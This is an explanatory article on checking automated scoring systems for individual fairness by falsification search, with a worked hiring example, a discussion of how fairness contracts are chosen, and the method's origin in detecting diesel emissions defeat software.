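# Finding unfair scores by falsification search: a method for human reviewers of automated scoring systems

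## Automated scores, human reviewers and the search for counterexamples

An automated scoring system is a computer program that takes data about a person and returns a score. Universities, employers, banks and landlords use such scores to decide whom to admit, hire, lend to or accept as a tenant, and often reject applications that score below a cut-off. The program may be a simple weighted sum or a neural network with millions of parameters. Falsification search checks such a system for unfair scores. In engineering, falsification means searching for an input that breaks a stated requirement, guided by a number that measures how close each tried input came to breaking it. Here the requirement is that similar people get similar scores. For each applicant, a search program makes up similar applicants, submits them to the scoring system, and looks for one whose score is very different. If it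 finds one, a human reviewer sees the pair and decides whether anything justifies the difference.

Automated scoring systems have human reviewers partly because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain this requirement and distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or override a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor the system's aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign it. They also warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real power to do so.

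In *Taming the AI Monster*, Baum, Biewer and colleagues imagine an admissions officer at a large university who oversees a scoring system, P, in real time and may overrule its scores. P rates applicants to a PhD programme on the rank of their last university, their grade average and a test result. The officer rejects everyone below a threshold unless she finds something wrong with the score. Suppose the threshold is 50 and an applicant has 41. She can check that the grades are correct, and she may feel that 41 is a bit low. But she cannot see what P would have given someone with the same grades and test result from the university one place down the ranking. To tell whether P treated this applicant like similar people, she would need at least one other score to compare. Baum and colleagues conclude that an overseer who cannot tell whether a decision was unfair has no reliable way of intervening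 when it is.

Reading more files may not give the reviewer the comparison she needs, because there may be no applicant nearly identical to the one she is judging. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) make the same point from the applicant's side. If the university compared real applicants only with each other, an applicant would have to be lucky enough to have a rival whose file exposed the unfairness. Memory is another obstacle. Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, reports on several studies in which students examined a hypothetical company with sex discrimination in all ten departments. Half of them saw the sex, performance and salary data in one large table, and the other half saw it one department at a time. Those with the table were much more likely to spot the discrimination. The students were looking for a pattern across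 groups rather than judging one score, but a reviewer working through a queue of applications also sees her evidence piece by piece.

### Two standards of fairness

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that someone has to choose a standard for unfairness before anyone can detect it. Researchers have proposed dozens of standards, most of which belong to one of two families.

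Group fairness requires that rates of outcomes or errors be similar across groups, such as men and women. Its simplest version, statistical parity (or demographic parity), requires that the same share of each group get the good outcome. Anyone with the totals can check it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a system that invites three of ten female candidates and four of ten male candidates to interview. Women are therefore invited at 75 percent of the men's rate, below the minimum that the system's provider has set in the example. Even then, the overseer or her supervisor will often have to decide whether the result is unfair.

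Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar scores. It goes back to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who turned it into an inequality. They start from a distance function $d$, a rule that states in numbers how different two people are for the task at hand, and they let the system draw lots, so that each person has a probability of each outcome. For every two people $x$ and $y$ the system $M$ must then satisfy

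$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With only two outcomes, admission and rejection, and the simplest choice of $D$, this is easy to read: if two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of admission may differ by at most 0.1.

A system can pass either standard and fail the other:

- Ten women and ten men with matching records apply, and the system invites the four best men and the four weakest women. The invitation rates are equal, yet the best woman stays at home while a man with the same record gets an interview.
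- A lender shows a good offer to everyone with a high credit score and a poor offer to everyone with a low one. People with similar credit see the same offer, yet if one group mostly has low scores, most of that group sees the poor offer.

The interview case is realistic. Dwork and colleagues mention firms where auditors made sure that enough minority candidates were interviewed but nobody took much care to interview the best ones. They also supply the loan case, with a numerical example. In a population of 1,000, suppose 100 people belong to a minority. Ninety of them have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900. The poor offer then reaches 90 percent of the minority and 10 percent of everyone else. This doesn't breach individual fairness, because the distance function places people with low and high credit far apart. A hostile lender could replace the poor offer with an insulting one,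 which would drive away nearly the whole minority and lose the lender little other business.

Dwork and colleagues proved that, for the simplest choice of $D$ and distances of at most 1, the largest difference in outcome rates that an individually fair system can show between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them. This is the least average distance over which one would have to move the members of one group to make it look like the other. In the loan example, if people in the same credit class are 0 apart and people in different classes are 1 apart, the earthmover distance is 0.8, so the lender's gap of 80 percentage points is the largest that individual fairness allows. Individual fairness leads to statistical parity when two groups have much the same qualifications, but not when they differ a lot, and then somebody has to decide which standard matters more. *On the (In)Compatibility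 between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes that adjusting the outputs afterwards to force parity may break individual fairness.

Individual fairness is a more useful standard than group fairness for a reviewer with one file open, because it applies to the applicant she is looking at. Gaube and colleagues place the monitoring of group fairness in longer-term oversight, over many decisions. But individual fairness depends entirely on the distance function, and nobody has a general method for choosing one. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) says it is unclear how decision-makers should obtain a map of which people are similar. Dwork and colleagues count this among the most challenging parts of their framework. They wanted the distances to be public and open to revision, and suggested that a regulator might impose them or a civil rights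 organisation might propose them. A falsification search faces the same difficulty, because someone must first write down a fairness contract, which consists of a distance function for applicants, another for scores, and the largest score gap allowed at each distance between applicants.

### Testing from the outside

Reviewers and auditors can seldom look inside a scoring system. Intellectual property law usually protects commercial software from inspection, and a machine-learned model may be hard to interpret even for its owner. They can still do black-box testing, which NIST, the American standards institute, defines as a method that assumes no knowledge of the internal structure of the thing under test. The tester submits an input and reads the score. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), the system is just an interface that takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1. *Robust Decentralized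 Fairness Auditing* (2026) relies only on the auditor's questions and the system's answers, and disregards whatever the platform has published about its system.

The tester does control the choice of inputs, which *P2NIA* (2025) calls the fundamental lever in this kind of audit. The admissions officer does not need a real applicant from the next university down the ranking, because she (or a program working for her) can enter a made-up one and read the score. Such an applicant is a synthetic counterpart. The procedure is the same for a weighted sum and a neural network because it uses only inputs and scores.

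The drawback is that each query reveals the score of only one possible applicant. If a file consists of just five marks, each a whole number from 0 to 100, there are more than ten billion possible files, so a tester has to choose which ones to try.

### Sampling, search and proof

Random testing draws inputs independently from a fixed distribution, without using earlier results to choose the next. It estimates how common violations are. If a tester draws 3,000 pairs of similar applicants and finds no violation, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one pair in 1,000 violates the requirement. That is useful for judging the system as a whole, but it barely helps a person whose score is one of the rare violations. If one pair in 10,000 is a violation, 1,000 random draws will find no violation about 90 percent of the time. The estimate also holds only for the distribution that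 the tester drew from, and *P2NIA* argues that auditors who work without the platform's help can't be expected to know the right one.

Much recent work on black-box auditing uses sampling to measure group fairness. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the auditor queries the system on a set of people, computes the gap between two groups, and passes the provider if the gap is below a tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reveals the members of a fixed pool one at a time and treats the audit as a running statistical test. Such an audit needs enough people to distinguish a real gap from chance. In the interview example, the system invited three women and four men. If it invited both sexes at the same underlying rate of 35 percent, samples of ten women and ten men would still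 produce unequal counts about four times out of five.

Guided search looks for a single violation instead of estimating how common violations are. After each try, the search program calculates how close the pair came to breaking the limit and uses that number to choose the next pair. Because it concentrates on pairs where violations seem likely, the share of violations among its tries doesn't show how common they are among applicants. If the search succeeds, the reviewer has a specific pair of applicants whose scores she can compare, which an estimate can't give her. If it fails, she learns how close the worst pair it tried came to the limit. A failed search doesn't show that the applicant's score is fair, because it may have run out of time before reaching a pair that breaks the limit.

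Only a proof can rule out violations. For a very small system, the proof can consist of checking every case. Three inputs with ten possible values each make 1,000 possible applicants and 499,500 pairs, and a computer can check all of them without access to the model's internals, provided the system always gives the same file the same score. A proof for a much larger system requires that access. The prover translates the model into mathematical constraints and uses a solver to determine whether any two inputs could violate the requirement. The result covers inputs that nobody has tried, but the work can grow very quickly with the size of the model. Baum and colleagues name a 2020 verification method by John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha as one of the closest to their own. They consider it difficult to use during review because it is limited to particular kinds of model and assesses the system as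 a whole instead of one applicant's score.

Computer scientists have two words for these differences. A method is sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it finds every violation that exists. Guided search is sound, for a rather humble reason: it reports a pair only after reading both scores and comparing the gap with the limit. Random testing of pairs is sound for the same reason. Neither is complete. An exact proof procedure is both, when it finishes. (Papers on software verification often apply the two words to certificates of safety instead of reports of violations, and there the meanings swap.)

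Soundness guarantees only that a reported counterexample is real under the chosen distances and limits. The synthetic counterpart may be someone who could never exist, or there may be a good reason to treat two similar people differently. Biewer and colleagues deliberately accept these false alarms because they would rather have a competent reviewer dismiss an implausible comparison than have the search miss an unfair score. They also think it would be wrong to let the tool decide without her. The lack of completeness worries them more, and they want the tool designed so that it doesn't suggest a system is proven fair to an applicant when the search finds no counterexample.

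The same group proposed giving a reviewer such a search for every applicant. Its eight researchers work in computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, most of them at Saarland University and TU Dresden. They posted their article, *Software doping analysis for human oversight*, in August 2023, and the journal *Formal Methods in System Design* published it in April 2024. The search technique grew out of work on diesel cars whose software cleaned the exhaust properly only during official tests. The group's only example of scoring people was the imaginary university. In the 2023 version, they write that they presented the approach "using a toy example" and do not claim that it is ready for real use. They left open which fairness contracts are suitable. They also limited the method to unfairness that the scoring system itself introduces, so it does not cover unfairness caused by skewed input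 data or by reviewers who misread a score. They planned studies in which people make hiring decisions with and without the tool, but had not yet carried them out.

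## A hiring score worked by hand: what counts as a violation

In an appendix to their article, Biewer and colleagues give a hiring example small enough to check with a calculator. Each applicant has five marks between 0 and 1, for education, work experience, personality, mental ability and special skills such as foreign languages. A mark of 0 means completely unsuitable in that respect, and 1 means perfect. The scoring system P converts each mark into a subscore between 0 and 0.2 and adds them up, so the total also lies between 0 and 1. The first four subscores rise until the mark reaches 0.8 and then slowly fall, because P treats applicants above that mark as overqualified. Special skills matter less, but the job still requires a minimum, so the skill subscore jumps at a mark of about 0.19.

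To measure how similar two applicants are, the example uses the ordinary straight-line distance between their two sets of marks, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. For applicants $x$ and $y$ with marks $x_1, \dots, x_5$ and $y_1, \dots, y_5$,

$$d_{In}(x, y) = \sqrt{\frac{(x_1-y_1)^2 + \dots + (x_5-y_5)^2}{5}}.$$

The distance between two scores, $d_{Out}$, is just the size of the difference between them.

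### One constant for every pair

In the inequality that Dwork and colleagues proposed, the outcomes of two people may differ by no more than the people themselves do. This is a Lipschitz condition, the mathematical name for a cap on how fast one quantity can change as another changes. Biewer and colleagues apply it to a system that gives every applicant a fixed score, and they write in a constant $L$ as an exchange rate between the two distances. For all possible applicants $x$ and $y$,

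$$d_{Out}(P(x), P(y)) \le L \cdot d_{In}(x, y).$$

Dwork and colleagues manage without $L$ because multiplying every distance between people by $L$ has the same effect.

An applicant called John has 0.5 for each of his first four marks, and each earns him 0.12. His skill mark is 0.20, just above the jump, and earns him 0.05, so his total is 4 × 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.53. Synthia, a synthetic counterpart, has the same marks except for a skill mark of 0.19. This is just below the jump and earns her 0.02, so her total is 0.50. The distance between them is √(0.01²/5), or about 0.0045, and their scores differ by 0.03, so $L$ must be at least 6.7 for the pair to satisfy the condition. Biewer and colleagues consider such a small jump normal and therefore fair, so they set $L$ to 6.7.

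Suppose the employer then changes the system so that the skill subscore jumps much more at a mark of 0.13. John's skill mark now adds 0.19 to his total, which rises to 0.67. Another counterpart, Synclair, has the same first four marks as John and a skill mark of 0.13, which adds only 0.01, so her total is 0.49. Biewer and colleagues assume that this is unfair, because a small difference in one of the less important marks puts her total 0.18 below his. But she and John are 0.0313 apart, and 6.7 × 0.0313 is 0.21, so the gap satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

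No other value of $L$ would work. $L$ would have to be below 0.18/0.0313, or about 5.75, to forbid the gap between John and Synclair, but at least 6.7 to permit the gap between John and Synthia. The condition limits only the ratio of score gap to applicant distance, and that ratio is higher for the harmless gap between John and Synthia.

### A limit that varies with distance

Biewer and colleagues therefore replace the constant with a function $f$, which takes the distance between two applicants and returns the largest score gap allowed at that distance. This completes the fairness contract, $\langle d_{In}, d_{Out}, f \rangle$. P is fair under the contract for a set $I$ of actual applicants if, for every $x$ in $I$ and every possible applicant $y$,

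$$d_{Out}(P(x), P(y)) \le f(d_{In}(x, y)).$$

The Lipschitz condition is the special case where $f(d) = L \cdot d$ and $I$ contains every possible applicant. Normally $I$ is much smaller and contains only real applicants, so each pair includes a real applicant. Biewer and colleagues argue that it hardly matters in practice whether a system would be unfair to one of two imaginary people.

For the hiring example they choose an $f$ in three pieces:

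$$f(d) = \begin{cases} 0.001 + 8d & \text{for } 0 \le d \le 0.01 \\ 0.001 + 4d & \text{for } 0.01 < d \le 0.1 \\ 0.001 + 2d & \text{for } 0.1 < d \le 1 \end{cases}$$

The multiplier is generous for near-identical applicants, which leaves room for small jumps, and stricter for applicants further apart. The extra 0.001 keeps the limit above zero, because a later step divides by it. The fairness score of a pair is the allowed gap minus the actual gap,

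$$F(x, y) = f(d_{In}(x, y)) - d_{Out}(P(x), P(y)),$$

and a pair is a violation if its fairness score is below zero.

| | John and Synthia, original system | John and Synclair, altered system |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant distance | 0.0045 | 0.0313 |
| Scores | 0.53 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.49 |
| Actual gap | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Allowed gap with $L$ = 6.7 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Allowed gap with the three-piece $f$ | 0.037 | 0.126 |
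| Fairness score | +0.007 | −0.054 |

The small jump now passes and the big one doesn't, as Biewer and colleagues wanted. The fairness score also guides the search for counterparts, and reviewers see it divided by the allowed gap.

A positive fairness score rules out a violation only for that pair, though, and John has many other possible counterparts. Consider one with a skill mark of 0.195, halfway between him and Synthia. If the skill subscore climbs evenly between 0.19 and 0.20, this counterpart scores 0.015 less than John, which is within the limit of 0.019. If the whole jump happens just above 0.195, the counterpart scores the full 0.03 less than John at the same distance, and the fairness score is −0.011. John's treatment under the original system would then be a violation, even though his comparison with Synthia was fine. At very small distances the limit shrinks to almost 0.001,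 so this $f$ forbids any sudden jump larger than that, at least for applicants close enough to it. A Lipschitz condition also forbids sudden jumps, whatever the constant.

### Why the counterpart is made up

The fairness score of a pair stays the same if the two applicants swap places, so let Synclair be the real applicant, with a score of 0.49. Suppose every other applicant is far stronger in every respect. Comparing her with them shows no violation, because the contract allows large score gaps between applicants this different. Only a comparison with a made-up John shows that a slightly better skill mark would have raised her score to 0.67. Baum and colleagues would also keep the real applicants out of the contract, because tailoring its limits to particular people could itself be unfair.

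The drawback is that some counterparts are implausible. This is unlikely in the hiring example, where a person with a skill mark of 0.20 is as believable as one with 0.13. It's a bigger problem when the entries in a file constrain one another. If a file listed age and years of work experience, a small change to a real applicant's file could produce a 25-year-old with fifteen years in the trade. Under the contract's three-piece $f$, the allowed gap between scores reaches 1 when two applicants are about 0.5 apart. No two scores can differ by more than 1, so pairs more than about 0.5 apart can never be violations.

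### How easily the verdict changes

Whether a fairness score falls below zero depends as much on the contract as on the scoring system. The next table leaves all the marks and scores unchanged and varies one feature of the contract at a time.

| Change to the contract | John and Synthia | John and Synclair |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.007 | −0.054 |
| The skill mark counts three times in the distance | +0.023 | +0.004 |
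| The skill mark counts half | −0.002 | −0.086 |
| First multiplier of $f$ is 6 instead of 8 | −0.002 | −0.054 |
| Second multiplier of $f$ is 6 instead of 4 | +0.007 | +0.009 |
| Files contain five more marks, identical for all three people | −0.004 | −0.090 |

Each of these changes is easy to defend, and each flips one of the two verdicts. Biewer and colleagues describe the skill mark as less important than the other marks, yet their distance function gives all five the same weight. An employer who halved the weight of skills for this reason would make the supposedly harmless jump a violation. An employer hiring interpreters might instead triple the original weight, and then the big jump would no longer be a violation. The last row is perhaps the most awkward, because the verdict changes without anyone changing their mind about fairness. The formula divides by the number of marks, so adding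 five columns to the file moves people closer together if their new marks are the same.

The gap allowed by the three-piece $f$ also drops abruptly, from 0.081 at a distance of exactly 0.01 to 0.041 just beyond it. A score gap of 0.06 is therefore acceptable for two applicants who are 0.010 apart, a violation at 0.012, and acceptable again at 0.015. This would be hard to explain to applicants who are 0.012 apart. Changing the second piece to 0.041 + 4*d* would remove the drop by joining it to the first. Both original verdicts would stay the same, although the fairness score of John and Synclair would rise from −0.054 to −0.014.

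The contract also depends on the scale of the scores. If the employer halves every score that the altered system produces, John gets 0.335 and Synclair 0.245. The gap is now 0.09, within the limit of 0.126, but the ranking hasn't changed, and an employer who hires from the top will hire the same people. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, tried something similar with a model trained on data from COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Shah shrank the model's scores towards the midpoint until every gap was a tenth of its former size. The share of violations among the tested pairs fell from 22 percent to zero. No yes-or-no prediction changed, so accuracy stayed at 68.1 percent. Retraining the model under stricter limits, which does change how it treats people, reduced violations to 3.4 percent and accuracy to 67.2 percent. Shrinking the scores did make them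 worse as probabilities, so a tester who measures violations should also check how much information the scores still carry.

Cut-offs cause the opposite problem. John and Synthia's scores satisfy the original contract, but an employer who rejects everyone below 0.52 would keep John and reject Synthia. A contract could measure the distance between decisions instead of scores, with 0 for the same decision and 1 for different ones. But then almost every cut-off would produce violations, because two nearly identical people can always fall on either side of it. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by letting the system make random decisions, so that the chance of admission can change gradually instead of jumping at a cut-off, though few employers would like choosing people at random.

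Biewer and colleagues concede that no standard distance functions or limits exist, and that the systems one might want to check are still too diverse for recommendations. They contrast this with car emissions, for which earlier work had already proposed reasonable values. Other researchers have not found a default since. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) calls the choice of distance functions "hardly trivial" and says it generally requires deep knowledge of the field.

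The choice seems to matter more in some tasks than in others. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) compared several standard distance formulas on two simulated tasks. In job hiring they mostly gave similar results, but in fraud detection one of them led to a significantly different conclusion about the same notion of fairness. The hiring result is not very reassuring, because changing the weights alone was enough to change the result in the table above. A tester can check a given case by recalculating the fairness score under several defensible contracts and telling the reviewer whether the violation remains.

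### Asking people for the contract

Dwork and colleagues suggested asking a panel of experts how far apart selected pairs of people are. Because experts are expensive, they wanted to know how few questions would be enough to get every distance right to within some factor. The hiring example suggests how small that factor must be, because experts who were off by a factor of 1.5 could get two pairs wrong. John and Synclair stop being a violation if their true distance is more than about 1.43 times the calculated one, and John and Synthia become a violation if theirs is less than about 0.81 times the calculated one.

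People find it easier to compare distances than to put numbers on them. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore ask experts only whether person *i* is more similar to *j* or to *k*. From the answers, their algorithm learns a Mahalanobis distance, which is a straight-line distance with adjustable weights for the features and their combinations. The hiring example uses the version with equal weights. The method allows for mistakes by assuming that an expert usually picks the closer person and errs more often when *j* and *k* are almost equally close to *i*. Olson and colleagues proved that, under this model and some further assumptions about the data, the learned distance approaches the true one as the number of people grows.

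They then trained neural networks to be fair under the learned distance and measured how fair the networks were under the true one. On data about employment, credit card default and diabetes, and on artificial data, the two measurements differed by less than 1 percent. The researchers drew the true distance at random and simulated the answers instead of asking human experts. They used about half of all possible questions, which comes to about 840,000 answers for their artificial data set of 120 people. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a distance function if people have a consistent one in mind and are willing to answer that many questions. It also doesn't determine $f$, because knowing who is closer to whom doesn't settle how large a score gap is acceptable.

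Someone must also decide which features the distance should include, and disputes about this are moral as well as statistical. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment on whether race should count when comparing defendants. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom a similarity function rates as highly similar but whose risk scores are very different, and they judge whether the difference is fair. If they see nothing unfair in many of these pairs, the function has presumably matched people who are not alike in the ways that matter. The researchers would leave race out if a function that includes it did significantly worse on this test than one without any disputed features.

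The file may also lack something that people care about. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) found that the overall distance between two people depended more on how a feature changed over time than on its aggregate value. In the hiring example, the file doesn't record how an applicant reached an education mark of 0.5, so no choice of weights can separate someone who worked her way up to it from an otherwise identical applicant who slipped down to it.

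Shah's study comes closest to specifying a whole contract, because Shah asked people about both similarity and acceptable gaps. For each of two populations of defendants, African-American and Caucasian, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of profiles that left out race, and Shah fitted a distance function to the majority answers. Then thirty Black and thirty white respondents each looked at 200 pairs that the fitted distance classed as similar and said whether the gap between the two risk scores was acceptable, giving 12,000 judgments in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical Black respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a gap of 0.039, and the typical white respondent a gap of 0.063.

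The difference between the panels could be due to chance, as the statistical tests were inconclusive. Respondents within each panel also disagreed considerably, with agreement scores of 0.40 and 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. Shah also calculated a stricter limit for each respondent, below which that person accepted at least 90 percent of the gaps. Among the white respondents, the middle half of these limits ran from 0.035 to 0.178. A contract based on the typical answer would therefore be too strict for many respondents and too lax for many others.

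These judgments supply a single limit for all pairs that count as similar, and Shah notes that making the limit grow with distance would be an additional assumption. A single limit would be enough for John's two comparisons. If the contract allowed a score gap of up to 0.063 between any two applicants less than 0.05 apart and set no limit for the rest, Synthia's 0.03 would pass and Synclair's 0.18 would be a violation, just as with the three-piece $f$. The difficulty would be at the boundary, because two applicants 0.049 apart must have scores within 0.063 of each other, while the scores of two applicants 0.051 apart may differ by any amount. Shah shows that a tiny error in a distance close to the boundary can change whether the limit applies.

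## Diesel cars: how the search runs

The method began with a contract for diesel cars, which had the same simple form, with one limit for all similar cases and none for the rest. Before a car model goes on sale in the European Union, the manufacturer has to show in a laboratory that it meets the emissions rules. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a prescribed speed profile, called a test cycle. At the time of the diesel scandal there was only one, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which sets the car's speed for each of 1,180 seconds. Engineers knew it in advance, so they could write software that detected the test, cleaned the exhaust properly while it lasted, and cleaned it much less on the road. In 2014 and 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered such software in several Volkswagen models. Other manufacturers were found to have done the same and had to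 recall millions of cars.

Software doping is the deliberate inclusion by a manufacturer of hidden functions that don't serve the user or society. In *Software Doping*, Biewer (2023) contrasts it with ordinary bugs, which are usually small coding errors that the manufacturer wants to find and may well find before selling the product. Doping can take up a considerable part of the program, and the manufacturer already knows about it, so someone outside the company has to discover it in the finished product.

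That person has to decide how to drive the car. Repeating the official cycle doesn't help, because the car's emissions are low on it. An ordinary road trip may show high emissions, but the manufacturer can reply that hard driving always produces more. A cycle that stays close to the official one avoids both problems. In Biewer's example, a car emits 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre on the NEDC and 240 when someone drives the same cycle 5 km/h slower throughout. Such a small change in driving shouldn't triple the emissions. The EU has since added tests on public roads and introduced a more realistic laboratory test, but that laboratory test still uses a single cycle.

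### Robust cleanness and its margin

D’Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, in *Is your software on dope?* (2017), gave several formal definitions of clean software. Robust cleanness is the one that suits cars best. It says that any input within a set distance of the standard test must give an output within a set distance of the standard output. Let $s$ be the standard cycle, $s'$ any other cycle, and $E$ the average emissions over a whole cycle. A car is robustly clean if, for every $s'$,

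$$|s_t - s'_t| \le \kappa_i \text{ in every second } t \quad \text{implies} \quad |E(s) - E(s')| \le \kappa_o.$$

The constant $\kappa_i$ (kappa) is the largest difference in speed at which two cycles still count as similar, and $\kappa_o$ is the largest difference in emissions allowed between them. D'Argenio and colleagues also defined a more general version, which replaces the two constants with a function $f$. Biewer and colleagues later used that version for their fairness contract.

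The definition compares a car only with itself, so a car that pollutes equally heavily on every driving cycle counts as robustly clean. Similarly, a scoring system that gives everyone the same low score satisfies every fairness contract. Under the formal definitions, software is doped if it fails the chosen test of cleanness, whether or not anyone intended it to.

A real car never emits exactly the same amount twice, so the full definition has two conditions. First, any amount the car could emit on a nearby cycle must be close to some amount it could emit on the standard cycle. Second, any amount it could emit on the standard cycle must be close to some amount it could emit on the nearby cycle. Biewer points out that no test can check the second condition. This is not a problem for a scoring system that always gives the same file the same score, because the two conditions are then equivalent.

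The search also needs a number to guide it, like the fairness score in the hiring example. Engineers call this number robustness. Here it is a signed margin, the allowed gap minus the actual gap, and it is negative for a violation:

$$R(s') = \kappa_o - |E(s) - E(s')|.$$

If the contract allows a gap of 88 mg/km, the car that emits 80 on one cycle and 240 on the other has a margin of 88 − 160 = −72.

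More complicated requirements also reduce to a single margin. If a condition must hold throughout a drive, its margin for the drive is the lowest margin at any moment. If two conditions must both hold, the combined margin is the smaller of the two. So even for a requirement on speed, temperature and emissions over twenty minutes, the search has one number to lower.

### The algorithm, line by line

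The algorithm comes from research on machines controlled by software, such as gearboxes. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, described it as a random walk through the possible inputs, guided by the margin. Earlier researchers on doped software had worked out how to judge a test drive but had left open which cycles to drive. Biewer and Hermanns (2022), in *On the Detection of Doped Software by Falsification*, filled that gap by applying the random walk to emissions tests. It runs as follows:

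1. Take a starting input $w$ and calculate its margin $R(w)$. For a car, this could be the standard cycle itself, which has the highest possible margin because its gap is zero.
2. If the margin is zero or below, stop and report $w$. Otherwise go on.
3. Make a new input $w'$ by changing $w$. The rule for doing this is called the proposal scheme.
4. Run the system on $w'$, calculate the new margin $R(w')$, and from it the acceptance probability $\alpha = \exp(-\beta(R(w') - R(w)))$. The number $\beta$ (beta) is a setting that the tester chooses.
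5. Draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1. If $r$ is at most $\alpha$, replace $w$ with $w'$. If not, keep $w$. Go back to step 2.

The basic algorithm runs until it finds a violation, so it may never stop. Biewer and colleagues added a timeout of 3,000 rounds, after which their version returns the input with the lowest margin so far. It must record that input separately, because the walk may have moved on to a worse one. A careful tester would also check cases where the walk stops at a margin of exactly zero, since a gap equal to the limit is still allowed.

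Suppose that margins are on the scale of the hiring scores, $\beta$ is 10, and the current input has a margin of 0.12. The first proposal has a margin of 0.11, which is 0.01 lower, so $\alpha$ is exp(0.1), or about 1.11. No random number between 0 and 1 exceeds that, so the search always accepts the proposal. For the same reason, it accepts every fall in the margin, however small.

The next proposal is worse, with a margin of 0.21. The rise is 0.10, so $\alpha$ is exp(−1), or about 0.37. If the random number is below $\alpha$, say 0.25, the search moves to the worse input; otherwise it stays where it is and tries a different change. Over many such proposals, it would accept about 37 percent.

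The search sometimes accepts a worse input, letting the margin rise for a while, so that it can get out of a local minimum. A local minimum is an input that every small change makes worse. A search that accepted only improvements would get stuck there, even if there was a violation a little further on.

### Choosing β and the step size

The value of $\beta$ determines how readily the search accepts a rise. The table shows the acceptance probability for three sizes of rise.

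| Rise in the margin | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.30 | 74% | 5% | practically never |

With $\beta$ at 1, the search accepts nearly every move, so the margin has little effect on where it goes. With $\beta$ at 100, it goes straight to the nearest low point and stays there. Breaking a climb into smaller steps doesn't make the search more likely to accept the whole climb. At $\beta$ = 10, it accepts a single rise of 0.20 about 14 percent of the time. It accepts a rise of 0.10 about 37 percent of the time, so it accepts two in a row about 14 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14).

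The right $\beta$ also depends on the units. If margins are in milligrams per kilometre, a search with a $\beta$ of 10 accepts a rise of 1 mg/km about five times in 100,000. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it accepts a rise of 10 mg/km 37 percent of the time. Biewer and colleagues don't give the value they used for the cars.

Abbas and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during the search to keep the numbers of accepted and rejected proposals about equal. They raised $\beta$ when the search accepted too many proposals and lowered $\beta$ when it rejected too many.

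The other main choice is how much the proposal scheme changes the input each time. If it changes the speed in one second of the NEDC by 1 km/h, emissions will hardly change, so the search will accept most proposals but need a great many to make progress. If it redraws all 1,180 speeds, the new cycle is unrelated to the old one, and the search loses most of its advantage over random testing. Moderate steps let the search build on earlier results and still explore a range of cycles. Abbas and colleagues say that finding a scheme that works well for a particular problem takes experimentation.

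One scheme, called hit-and-run, is useful when inputs have to stay within limits. It picks a random direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to the input, and calculates how far the input can move forwards or backwards in that direction before it breaks a limit. Then it picks a random point within that range, usually not too far from the current input.

A long input can be reduced to a few numbers before the search. In one test, Abbas and colleagues simulated a car with an automatic gearbox and searched for a way of pressing the accelerator that would take the car over 120 km/h and the engine over 4,500 revolutions per minute. The accelerator can move at any time during the 30-second simulation, but they described its position with only seven numbers, one for each stretch of time. In the run they show, the search succeeded after 41 simulations. On a harder requirement for the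 same gearbox, the search found a violation in 51 of 100 runs and random sampling found none, although random sampling did slightly better on two easier requirements.

Abbas and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the proposal scheme, a long enough walk visits each input with a frequency proportional to $\exp(-\beta R)$. With $\beta$ at 10, an input with a margin of 0.11 then turns up 2.7 times as often as one with a margin of 0.21. One of the conditions is that the scheme must be able to get from any input to any other, so a long enough walk will reach any violation. But the number of steps needed grows with the number of possible inputs and can be very large, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a search that stops after 3,000 rounds.

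### Leaving out irrelevant cycles

Even near the NEDC there are far too many cycles to try. If speeds are whole numbers and each may differ from the NEDC's by up to 15 km/h, a tester has at least 16 choices in every second, which makes more than 10<sup>1,400</sup> combinations. No car could drive most of them, because the speed would change too sharply from one second to the next. A proposal scheme can exclude these by allowing only speed changes that a car could manage.

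Far more cycles stray outside the 15 km/h band than stay inside it, and those outside can't be violations, because the contract sets no limit for them. A search that allowed them would have to find cycles that stay inside the band for all 1,180 seconds and also make the emissions differ. The margin gives little guidance on staying inside the band, because a high margin can mean either that the cycle strayed too far from the standard or that it stayed close and produced similar emissions. Biewer and colleagues therefore restrict the search in advance to cycles inside the band. The margin then depends on emissions alone, which they say makes the search significantly more efficient.

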